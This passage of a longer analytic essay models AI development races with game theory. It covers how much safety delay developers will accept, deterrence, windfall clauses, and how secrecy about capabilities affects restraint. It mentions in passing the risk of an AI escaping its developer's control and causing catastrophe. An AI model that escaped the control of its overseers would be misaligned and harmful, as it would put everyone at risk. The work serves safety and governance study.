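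AI that speeds up its own development was part of the cause in about 96% of the cases with a 100-fold gap. In nearly all of the rest, the leader opened the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. A post with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that a country may not need to win the race for the best model, since building infrastructure and putting AI to use may be enough, and mentions China's capacity for both. If so, a developer that delays its best model for safety could still end up with much of the prize.

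### Theft, sabotage and nuclear weapons

The leader also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. He noted that Soviet spies were inside the American project to build the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to make its own. Aschenbrenner was less confident, and thought China could easily break into American AI companies and steal their algorithms, or even the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief that copied the weights and took fewer precautions could then overtake the original developer.

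In a 2026 post about AI competition in 2028, Anthropic argued that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones through talent, loopholes in chip export controls, and large-scale distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Anthropic competes with those labs and supports tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. But if the explanation is right, a follower can close a gap of several months without making the same discoveries itself. Some security work might then protect at least as much of a developer's lead from theft as it uses up by slowing the developer down.

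Rivals could also attack the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, for example by hacking or bombing its data centers. According to *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the three were concerned about both economic dominance and new weapons. Aschenbrenner also expected a strong incentive to disable a rival's computers before the rival gained an irreversible advantage. The threat of sabotage makes it less likely that the first developer can use its lead, but it might also make the leader hurry to finish before its rivals are ready to act.

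Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to the first developer taking everything. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI could make a first strike more effective without making it safe. A country can't rehearse such an attack on its real target, so it can't be nearly certain that the attack will work. They thought the stakes would be the same even if a strike were 95% effective, because ten of 200 warheads would survive, enough to destroy ten cities.

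Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could disable launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He may be right about what the technology could eventually do, but the leader would have to be sure that all of it would work on the first attempt, and be sure of this before others could respond. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a lead of a few months lets one country conquer another nuclear power. It is a weaker objection to claims of economic dominance, since a country can outgrow its rivals without attacking them.

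Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight its government, because it might gain control of it through lobbying, activism and less legitimate methods. On this route, the company would have to take over a government as well as build a technical lead.

### Whether the power would last

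Past leads faded partly because rulers depended on other people. Soldiers could rebel, officials could leave and foreign powers could form alliances. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could remove these checks within a country. A dictator could use robots as police and soldiers, monitor everyone and detect disloyalty with accurate lie detectors, leaving little chance of a coup or uprising.

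Keeping foreign rivals down is a separate problem, and controlling space is one possible way to do it. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to shut rivals out of space, and how rivals might fight back, for instance by jamming. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. The leader would have to keep winning such contests, and Sytsma's simulations suggest that a follower has the best chance of stopping the leader by acting while the economic gap is still small.

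A developer with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. Kokotajlo thought a project that had aligned its AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was sure to win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of the technology. If China believed that offer, it would have less to fear from losing and could accept a larger alignment tax.

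### Acting on a mistaken belief

A developer has to decide how much safety work to do before these disputes are settled. Its choice depends on what it believes, so a wrong belief that the winner takes everything has the same effect on its safety work as a correct one.

In the earlier examples, safety work raises the chance that a win is safe from 80% to 95%. For two evenly matched rivals at κ = 0.075, the longest tolerable delay is again 9.2 months if several companies share the benefits of AI and losing is worth 0.5, and 4.2 months if the winner takes everything and losing is worth 0. A developer that sees a 30% chance of a single winner values losing at 0.35 and would accept a delay of up to 6.8 months.

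The belief matters much more if it includes the idea that a slight lead decides the race. Suppose a developer believes that κ is 1 and losing is worth nothing, but in reality κ is 0.075 and losing is worth 0.5. Three months of safety work would raise its expected utility from 0.65 to 0.70. But the developer calculates that the work would lower it from 0.40 to 0.05, so it skips the work. If it then wins, the chance of a catastrophe is 20% instead of 5%.

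This kind of belief appears in public arguments for racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a supporter of rapid AI development, who wrote in 2026 that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The post argues that racing doesn't follow even if the winner does take everything. It considers the largest possible tax, which is not building superintelligence at all. If neither side builds, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gains W if its AI is safe and loses D if the AI escapes its control, which happens with probability P. Building alone is worse than a shared pause if

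P > W/(W + D)

The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. How bad losing would be doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that isn't building can't win. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, mutual racing is also an equilibrium. A developer that believes in a single winner may therefore still prefer to pause, but only if it expects its rival to pause too.

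### Paying before or after the speed-up

Safety work that a leader can do early in a race without losing its lead can make it fall behind later. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival and safety work would stop its progress for two months. AI then speeds up research tenfold for both developers, perhaps because the tools are available to everyone. The table gives progress in ordinary months, each equal to the progress a developer makes in one month before the speed-up.

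| | Safety work before the speed-up | Safety work after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's advantage at the start** | 6 ordinary months | 6 ordinary months |
| **Rival's progress during the work** | 2 ordinary months | 20 ordinary months |
| **Leader's position at the end** | 4 ordinary months ahead | 14 ordinary months behind |

After the speed-up, the leader's original advantage shrinks to 18 days. A leader that does the alignment work before the speed-up keeps a 12-day lead at the new pace, while one that waits until afterward ends up six weeks behind. For evenly matched rivals, if κ is 0.075 per month at the old pace, the tolerable delay falls from 4.2 months to 13 days.

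A tenfold speed-up is within the range researchers discuss. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI able to do research could compress decades of progress into years or months. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance of compressing more than ten years of AI progress into a short period at 20%. With a hundredfold speed-up, a six-month lead would shrink to less than two days.

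The result depends on the rival speeding up at the same time. If each developer's speed-up comes only from its own AI, as with Kokotajlo's cars, the leader speeds up six months before its rival, and two months of safety work leaves it four months ahead whether it does the work early or late. This matters for Aschenbrenner's proposal to build a lead of about two years and spend perhaps six months of it on safety in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If the lead stays at two years, the leader can spend those six months and remain well ahead. If a shared tenfold speed-up shrinks the lead to about ten weeks, the six-month delay would put the leader well behind.

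Late safety work also sets the leader back less if AI speeds it up as much as everything else. Two months of work would then take six days, and the leader would lose no more ground than if it had done the work early. But some steps, such as watching how a system behaves over time, may not get any faster. Developers also can't do all of the work in advance, because they can't test a system that doesn't exist yet. The leader may therefore lose the least ground by doing safety work before it knows exactly what it needs to fix.

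Developers may also misjudge when to start safety work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a series of cycles in which each generation of systems helps to build the next. Improvements compound if this feedback more than offsets the growing difficulty of further progress. In the model, compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without compounding. A developer that waits for a visible speed-up before starting its safety work may already have missed the months when that work would have set it back less.

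## Fear of the rival and fear of catastrophe

The tax a developer can tolerate depends on what it fears as well as on the length of its lead. It may fear that a rival might win and use its AI to dominate everyone else, or that somebody's AI might cause a catastrophe that harms winner and loser alike. The value of losing, w, combines these two fears, although they have opposite effects on the tolerable tax.

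We can separate the two fears by counting a safe victory as a gain of 1 and measuring the other outcomes as losses on the same scale. Suppose the rival's system would have an 80% chance of being safe, and safety work again raises the chance that the developer's own victory is safe from 80% to 95%. The table gives the largest proportional fall in its chance of winning that the developer would accept.

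| Harm from a rival's safe victory | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 27% | 67% | 95% |
| **1** | 16% | 51% | 90% |
| **10** | 3% | 16% | 63% |

The more a developer fears a rival's victory, the less of its chance of winning it will give up to do safety work. Fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect. When the two outcomes are equally bad, the developer accepts a 16% fall in its chance of winning, whether each outcome is as bad as winning is good or ten times as bad. If a catastrophe is far worse than a rival's victory, the developer would give up most of its chance of winning.

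### Why the cost of catastrophe can cancel out

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) argues that fear of catastrophe may not restrain a race at all. In the model, two developers can each deploy AGI at any moment, and the race ends when one of them does. Waiting makes a system safer, with diminishing returns. If two years of research make it 80% safe, four years make it 96% safe.

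Let s be the chance that the system is safe, V the value of the prize and I the cost of deploying. A catastrophe costs each developer D, whoever caused it. If the loser gets none of the prize, a developer's expected payoffs are

Deploying: sV − (1 − s)D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − s)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − s)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when the developer compares them. The developer deploys once V exceeds I/s, however large D is.

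Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 10. Each developer deploys if the prize is worth more than 1.25. If the prize is worth 2, a developer's expected loss is 1.4 if it deploys and 2 if it lets the rival deploy. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

Deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 3.75. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 3.75 the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the bottom of the range stays at 1.25 and the top rises to 26.25. A worse catastrophe doesn't change what the developers do, but it makes their behaviour more harmful.

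Tan infers that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. That holds if developers conclude only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. They might also conclude that their systems are less safe. If their estimate of s falls from 80% to 40%, the threshold for deploying doubles to 2.5, because they are less likely to collect the prize.

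### What the rival does if a developer waits

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A country that refrains from a first strike expects to survive, because its enemy also fears retaliation. Holding back is then worth about 0, and the more destructive a war would be, the more a country must stand to gain before it strikes. In the AI model, a developer that holds back expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system immediately, so holding back does not reduce the risk.

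D matters again if there is some chance that the rival will also hold back, in which case both get 0. The table shows how valuable the prize must be for a developer to deploy, with the same 80% safety and deployment cost of 1.

| Chance that the rival also holds back | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **10%** | 1.5 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
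| **100%** | 3.75 | 26.25 | 251.25 |

With only a 10% chance of mutual restraint, a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 makes the threshold 21 times as high. The cancellation is therefore exact only if a developer is certain that its rival will press on. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of other American AI companies voiced support after Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to pace the frontier. Such statements are easy to make, but they are some reason to doubt that a rival is certain to press on.

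*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice that comes before Tan's. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. If either country accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' expected payoffs by c.

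A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). Mutual restraint is stable if this gain is smaller than c. The table gives a country's expected payoff when A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.2 and c is 3.

| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline pace** | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| **Accelerate** | 5.4 | 3.0 |

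Accelerating against a rival that stays at baseline brings a gain of 2.4 and a loss of 3, so a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. If c were 2, accelerating would be better whatever the rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

The right-hand column shows Tan's cancellation. If the rival accelerates, both countries lose c either way, so accelerating is better by 2.4 however large c is. Mutual acceleration is therefore always an equilibrium in this model, even when mutual restraint is one too. Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues about the case where the rival accelerates, but they differ over whether a developer should assume it will.

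The tolerable tax depends heavily on this assumption. If the baseline pace delays a country and the logistic rule sets x, mutual restraint in the example is stable for a delay of up to 1.9 months when κ = 1 and up to 26 months when κ = 0.075. If c is at least half of A − B, mutual restraint is stable however long the delay. But if the rival accelerates, the country won't accept any delay, even if a catastrophe would be extremely harmful.

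Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which ordinary AI progress brings some income until AGI arrives. When c is 2, restraint would fail in a single round, but it can be stable over many rounds if a developer earns more per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating alone. The extra income must be 0.04 a round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 0.4 if the chance is 50%. In this version, restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, because there is less time to collect the income.

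Several other researchers argue that fear of catastrophe makes cooperation possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, in which states prefer to cooperate if they can trust one another to do so. They argue that the usual assumptions behind racing, that it offers a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

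Holding back can also be worthwhile against a rival that presses on, if a second developer would add to the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates as much risk as two, which they list as a limitation. If two created more risk, holding back would avoid the extra risk. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* similarly argues that if even a losing developer's AI is likely enough to cause a catastrophe, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

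### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's restraint can reduce the risk for a while even if its rival keeps racing. The state of the race at each moment consists of the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, which represents how far safety research has advanced. The threshold rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than the capability of a firm going at full speed.

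There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow with the firm's distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may run some distance past the threshold, but then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Firms that are tied advance together at the speed of safety research if they are at the threshold, pause if they are slightly above it, and race if they are far above it.

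Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits at full speed, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20% a year, g is one half, and the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year, the difference between α and β. If both go at half speed, profits grow by 5%, so pacing together is better for both if the risk of disaster is above 5% a year. If a firm's rival always races, the rival's progress reduces the firm's profits whatever the firm does. If the firm goes at half speed, it loses 15 points of growth, half of the 30% from its own progress, so slowing down is better only if the risk is above 15%.

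| Yearly risk above the threshold | General condition | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% | Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 15% | Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival keeps racing. The risk depends on the more capable firm, so a leader that slows to the speed of safety research removes all of the risk until the follower overtakes it. In Tan's game, by contrast, holding back never removes the risk.

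Between the cutoffs, a firm gains from slowing down only if its rival will slow down too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the safety threshold, the follower is slightly behind, and both use the racing strategy. If the leader slows until the follower catches up and then races again, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Two level firms would earn 0.40 each if they paced together forever, but neither can bring that about alone.

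In this model, the alignment tax is the slowdown that pacing requires, 1 − g. With a risk of 5% a year and the same profit rates, the firms can sustain a shared slowdown of up to 50%, and a leader would accept one of up to about 17% even against a rival that always races. Both limits grow in proportion to the risk.

Greater fear of the rival makes pacing easier to sustain here. If β were 25% instead of 20%, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 2.5%, because more of each firm's gain from racing would cancel out when both raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that fear of an adversary's decisive advantage supports cooperation as much as it supports racing. In the one-round game of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, a worse loss makes restraint harder, because a country that breaks away keeps its advantage. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model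 loses much of that advantage when its rival sees what it has done and races too.

Pacing also becomes harder if the firms start late. If the risk is 10% a year and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year, two level firms above the threshold would pause together only if safety research could catch up within about 3.2 years. Otherwise, they would rather race forever and accept the risk.

These results depend on safety research advancing at its own pace and costing the firms nothing. Real developers have to pay for some of that research, which slows their capability work further. But a disaster in the model hurts the firms only by ending their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

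### A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless

Fear of catastrophe can make a developer hurry if it believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. In Tan's model, the expected losses from catastrophe under the two systems then no longer cancel. The developer's advantage from deploying first grows by D times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. Tan calls this increase the saviour premium.

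Suppose a developer thinks its system is 80% safe and its rival's is 70% safe. If deploying costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 5, the saviour premium halves the prize needed to justify deploying, from 1.25 to 0.625. If a catastrophe costs 10, the developer deploys even if the prize is worth nothing. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes such a developer hurry more. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified taking part in the race this way.

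The same term has the opposite effect when the rival is safer. If the prize is worth 2 and a catastrophe is a loss of 100, a developer whose system is 80% safe gains 0.6 by deploying before an equally safe rival. If the rival's system is one percentage point safer, deploying first adds an expected loss of 1, so the developer would rather let the rival deploy. When a catastrophe is this bad, small differences in perceived safety matter more than the prize.

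The saviour premium is a reason to finish first, but the developer still gains from making its own system safer. The break-even formula shows how much delay the developer would accept to do so. If a catastrophe is so bad that the developer cares about nothing else, the value of losing is the chance that the rival's system is safe. The table again assumes evenly matched rivals and safety work that raises the chance of a safe victory from 80% to 95%.

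| Chance that the rival's system is safe | Largest fall in the chance of winning | Longest delay, κ = 0.075 | Longest delay, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | No limit | No limit |
| 50% | 33% | 9.2 months | 21 days |
| 20% | 20% | 5.4 months | 12 days |
| 0% | 16% | 4.2 months | 10 days |

If the developer thinks its rival's system would be as safe as its own rushed one, it has no reason to rush. If it thinks the rival is certain to cause a catastrophe, it accepts the same delay as a developer that gets nothing from losing. Distrust can therefore cut the tax the developer will tolerate from unlimited to a few months or days, but not to zero as long as the contest involves some luck.

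If two developers each think the other is reckless and at least one of them is wrong, better evidence about rivals' safety would raise the tax both would accept. If an outside audit persuaded a developer that its rival's system was 80% safe instead of 50%, the limit on its delay would disappear. Audits would have this effect only if rivals are safer than their competitors believe.

### Making it cost more to rush or less to lose

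Voluntary agreements to pause don't change the payoffs in Tan's model, so Tan proposes changing them directly. One way is to impose a financial penalty on a developer that deploys an unsafe system. Only the deploying developer pays the penalty, so it doesn't cancel out. Nobody could collect the money after an existential catastrophe, so Tan would require the developer to deposit it in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate.

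Tan sets the penalty at 2D, because a catastrophe costs each of the two developers D. In the original example, where D is 10, this raises the threshold for deploying from 1.25 to 6.25, the point at which the developers' combined gain covers their combined losses. A penalty of D would raise the threshold to 3.75, which is already enough to close the suicide region. Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks the rule is more practical for severe but survivable failures. A smaller deposit still raises the threshold somewhat.

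The other way is to give the loser part of the prize. If the loser's share is h, a developer deploys once the prize is worth more than I/((1 − 2h)s). The share that closes the suicide region is

h = (1 − s)D / (I + 2(1 − s)D)

In the example this is 40%, which raises the threshold to 6.25. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the necessary share is 49%. It never reaches 50%, because an equal split gives the developer that deploys first nothing extra.

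Tan suggests a windfall clause, a pledge to give away enormous profits, as a way to share the prize. But the original 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues sends the money to good causes, not to the loser. Giving the loser 40% of the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing by 80% of the prize, because the winner gives up what the loser gains. If both developers value a donation equally, it narrows the gap only by the amount donated, so they would need to pledge 80% to raise the threshold as much.

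*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also examines whether a front-runner would sign once it knows how large its lead is. Suppose its lead allows it to reach a safety level of 0.6, and it regards giving away the whole prize as 40% as bad as a disaster. If both developers pledge about 53% of the prize, the follower has less reason to overtake, and the front-runner can choose total safety. Its expected payoff after the donation rises from 0.60 to 0.79. A front-runner whose lead is already large enough for total safety would only lose money by signing.

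Developers might instead sign a pledge before they know who is ahead. Only pledging the entire prize then guarantees total safety, because any smaller pledge might be too weak if the race is very close. The paper concludes that developers would rarely want to withdraw later, but its own formulas suggest that front-runners often would.

Its main example has two developers, an enmity of 0.5, and a maximum lead of twice the full alignment tax. If the developers again regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the winner gets 0.6 under the full pledge. A front-runner that could reach a safety level above 0.6 without the pledge would do better to withdraw, which is the case in about 72% of races. In most of those races the lead alone would be enough for total safety, so little would be lost. In the rest, the pledge protects everyone only if the front-runner can't withdraw.

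A windfall clause also works better between companies than between states. The losing state in Tan's game loses its sovereignty as well as its income, and a share of the winner's profits may not make up for that.

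## Not knowing how far along the rival is

A developer can match its safety work to its lead only if it knows how large the lead is. Companies and governments hide much of what their systems can do, so a developer has to guess how far along its rivals are. A wrong guess changes how large an alignment tax it thinks it can accept without losing the race.

### Overestimating a rival

Suppose again that safety work raises the chance of a safe victory from 80% to 95% and that losing is worth nothing. A developer is six months ahead of its only rival but may not know it. The table gives the longest delay it would accept, depending on what it believes about its lead.

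| What the leader believes | κ = 0.075 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **It is six months ahead (correct)** | 5.2 months | 4.3 months |
| **It is three months ahead** | 4.7 months | 1.6 months |
| **The rival is level** | 4.2 months | 10 days |
| **The rival is six months ahead** | 3.6 months | 5 days |

At κ = 1, a leader that wrongly thinks its rival is equally far along would refuse any safety work that takes longer than ten days, although a delay of more than four months would be acceptable. At κ = 0.075, the same mistake shortens the acceptable delay by only a month. The mistake also raises the risk of disaster in the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the front-runner always wins. At an enmity of 1, a front-runner whose lead is half the full alignment tax can do half of the full safety work. If it believes its lead is only a tenth of the tax, it does a tenth of the work, and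 the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%.

Secrecy can raise the tolerable tax when a developer is unsure of its rival's progress but not biased about it. At κ = 1, a developer that knows its rival is level accepts a delay of ten days. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to be six months ahead or six months behind, it accepts 4.3 months. It accepts the longer delay because delaying rarely loses the race if the rival is behind, and the developer would probably have lost anyway if the rival is ahead.

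For a developer with a secure lead, however, uncertainty shortens the delay it will accept. If it is equally likely to be twelve months ahead of its rival or level with it, its average lead is six months, but it accepts a delay of only about one month. A longer delay would make it too likely to lose the race if the two are level.

### What rivals do when they learn the truth

These calculations hold the rival's behaviour fixed. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let both sides respond to what they know. Their model keeps most of the 2013 race model but has two states instead of teams. A state's performance is again its capability minus its safety level.

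The better performer no longer wins for certain. Its odds of winning are e^(md), where d is its advantage in performance and m is a parameter called decisiveness. This is the logistic rule again, with m in place of κ and measured per full alignment tax instead of per month. At m = 6, an advantage equal to the full tax gives odds of about 400 to 1, and an advantage a tenth as large gives 1.8 to 1.

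Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the race for the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues, in which each state knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both. Telling both states the truth about their capabilities can make them safer or more reckless, because they compete less if they learn that they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close.

We can see both effects most easily at an enmity of 1, where a state values only its own safe victory. Let P be its chance of winning and s its safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises the chance of winning by ε × mP(1 − P), and each extra win is worth s. The cut also makes the state's existing wins riskier, which costs it εP. The gain equals the loss when

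s = 1/(m(1 − P))

A state that is unlikely to lose therefore chooses a high safety level. The table gives the results at m = 6 when both states know both capabilities.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| **Half the full tax** | 58% | 23% | 52% |
| **The full tax** | 95% | 20% | 19% |

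If μ were 1.44 and neither state knew its own capability or its rival's, both would choose a safety level of 86%. The race would be far more dangerous if they learned that their capabilities were equal, but the leader would choose a higher safety level if both learned that it was far ahead.

In one example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and safer when it is below 6, because close rivals respond most to a change in decisiveness. At an enmity of 1, the safety level of two states that know they are equally capable rises from 33% at m = 6 to 67% at m = 3 and 100% at m = 2. When capabilities are private, the eventual winner is usually well ahead, so a small fall in m hardly changes its chance of winning or its safety level.

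The κ that gives m = 6 depends on how long full safety takes. If it takes six months, m = 6 corresponds to κ = 1. If κ is 0.075, full safety would have to take 80 months for m to reach 6. So in this example, publishing capabilities would make the race safer on the loose estimates of contest sensitivity, but could make it more dangerous on the sharp ones.

Armstrong and colleagues stressed the danger under the heading "The curse of too much information". They suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. Their race is the limiting case of the newer model as m grows without bound, so the two models differ mainly in how much luck affects the result. Even in that limit, the risk in the example above is about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. It is 20% if the states don't know even their own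 capabilities, but a developer can hardly choose not to know its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a technology is new and high when it builds on an existing one or the remaining steps are clear. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could therefore raise the risk. A developer that wrongly believes the race has become decisive will cut its safety work to gain an advantage that the cuts won't give it.

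They also consider races in which the loser's system can contribute to a disaster. In all three cases, this leads both states to do less safety work, because each takes on the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If the two systems contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, states that know neither side's capability choose a safety level 55% as high as when only the winner's system matters.

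### The German bomb and the missile gap

In the Manhattan Project, the Americans raced to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War without knowing how far along their rival was. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to delay so that physicists could do more calculations and tests. The project's physicists showed that such a disaster was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until the first test in 1945.

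Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the Americans' choice of speed over safety partly to uncertainty about the German bomb programme. Germany never produced a bomb, and in 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. On this account, the Americans were leading the race but overestimated their rival.

The project also illustrates rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and the United States raised its spending sharply.

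But knowing more about Germany might not have slowed the Manhattan Project. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose. By then, fear of a German bomb can't have been the only reason to hurry.

The missile gap of the late 1950s is a clearer case of a wrong estimate. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

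Khrushchev's bluff was meant to persuade the Americans that they couldn't catch up, but it made them hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible account of Soviet strength might have prevented the race. The example supports their general point better than their model, which assumes that states are right on average about how strong a rival is likely to be, whereas the Air Force was wrong by a wide margin. The history also concerns a weapons buildup and doesn't show how much safety work the Americans gave up for it.

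Disclosure had the opposite effect in the space race. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was ahead and that the gap was small enough to close. Eisenhower then made the American programme a priority. Its first launch attempt failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958.

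### Secret sprints

The states in these races choose once and can't react to what their rivals do later. Armstrong and colleagues noted in passing that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, but their model doesn't include agreements. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, secrecy directly weakens restraint, since each firm holds back partly because it expects its rival to see a sprint and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh extend the model by hiding each firm's new capabilities for a fixed lag, L, until the firm deploys them. A system earns no profit and creates no risk while it is hidden. A firm that breaks an understanding that both will go slowly can therefore go at full speed for L while its rival, which sees only the old systems, keeps to the slower speed, g. By the time the rival notices, the firm has a lead of L × (1 − g). If the slower speed is half of full speed and the lag is six months,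 that lead is worth three months of work at full speed. The rival can then race, but it can't close the gap.

The table gives the largest shared slowdown the firms can sustain when they start level at the safety threshold. It uses the same profit rates as before, a 5% annual risk of disaster above the threshold, and a 15% annual discount rate.

| Lag before a rival can see new capabilities | Largest shared slowdown |
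|---|---|
| **None** | 50% |
| **Six weeks** | 49% |
| **Six months** | 46% |
| **One year** | 42% |
| **Two years** | 37% |
| **However long** | 17% |

The 17% in the last row is also the slowdown a leader would accept against a rival that always races. Secrecy can therefore remove only the part of the tolerable tax that depends on the rival's response. Learning of the rival's progress weeks late removes very little of that part here, but the same lag matters more as research speeds up. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-week lag would hide more than a year of progress at today's pace.

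A short lag can still make pacing unsustainable if the risk is barely high enough to allow it. With the same profit rates, firms can sustain half speed with a lag of up to six months if the yearly risk is 5.5%, one year if it is 6%, and nearly six years if it is 10%.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related model in which firms that stop can never restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the gain from advancing further against a stopped rival. If detection is slow, the firm that stops first loses profits to a rival that is still advancing, and the risk of disaster continues. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

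Faster detection doesn't always help. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when detection is quick. Fudenberg and Koh find that when each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops, better detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once. This happens because each firm now prefers to wait. Still faster detection restores that equilibrium.

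### How much companies keep inside

Real AI companies use systems that their rivals can't test. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's May 2026 report on the risks of AI agents inside companies as evidence of a gap between internal and deployed capabilities. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

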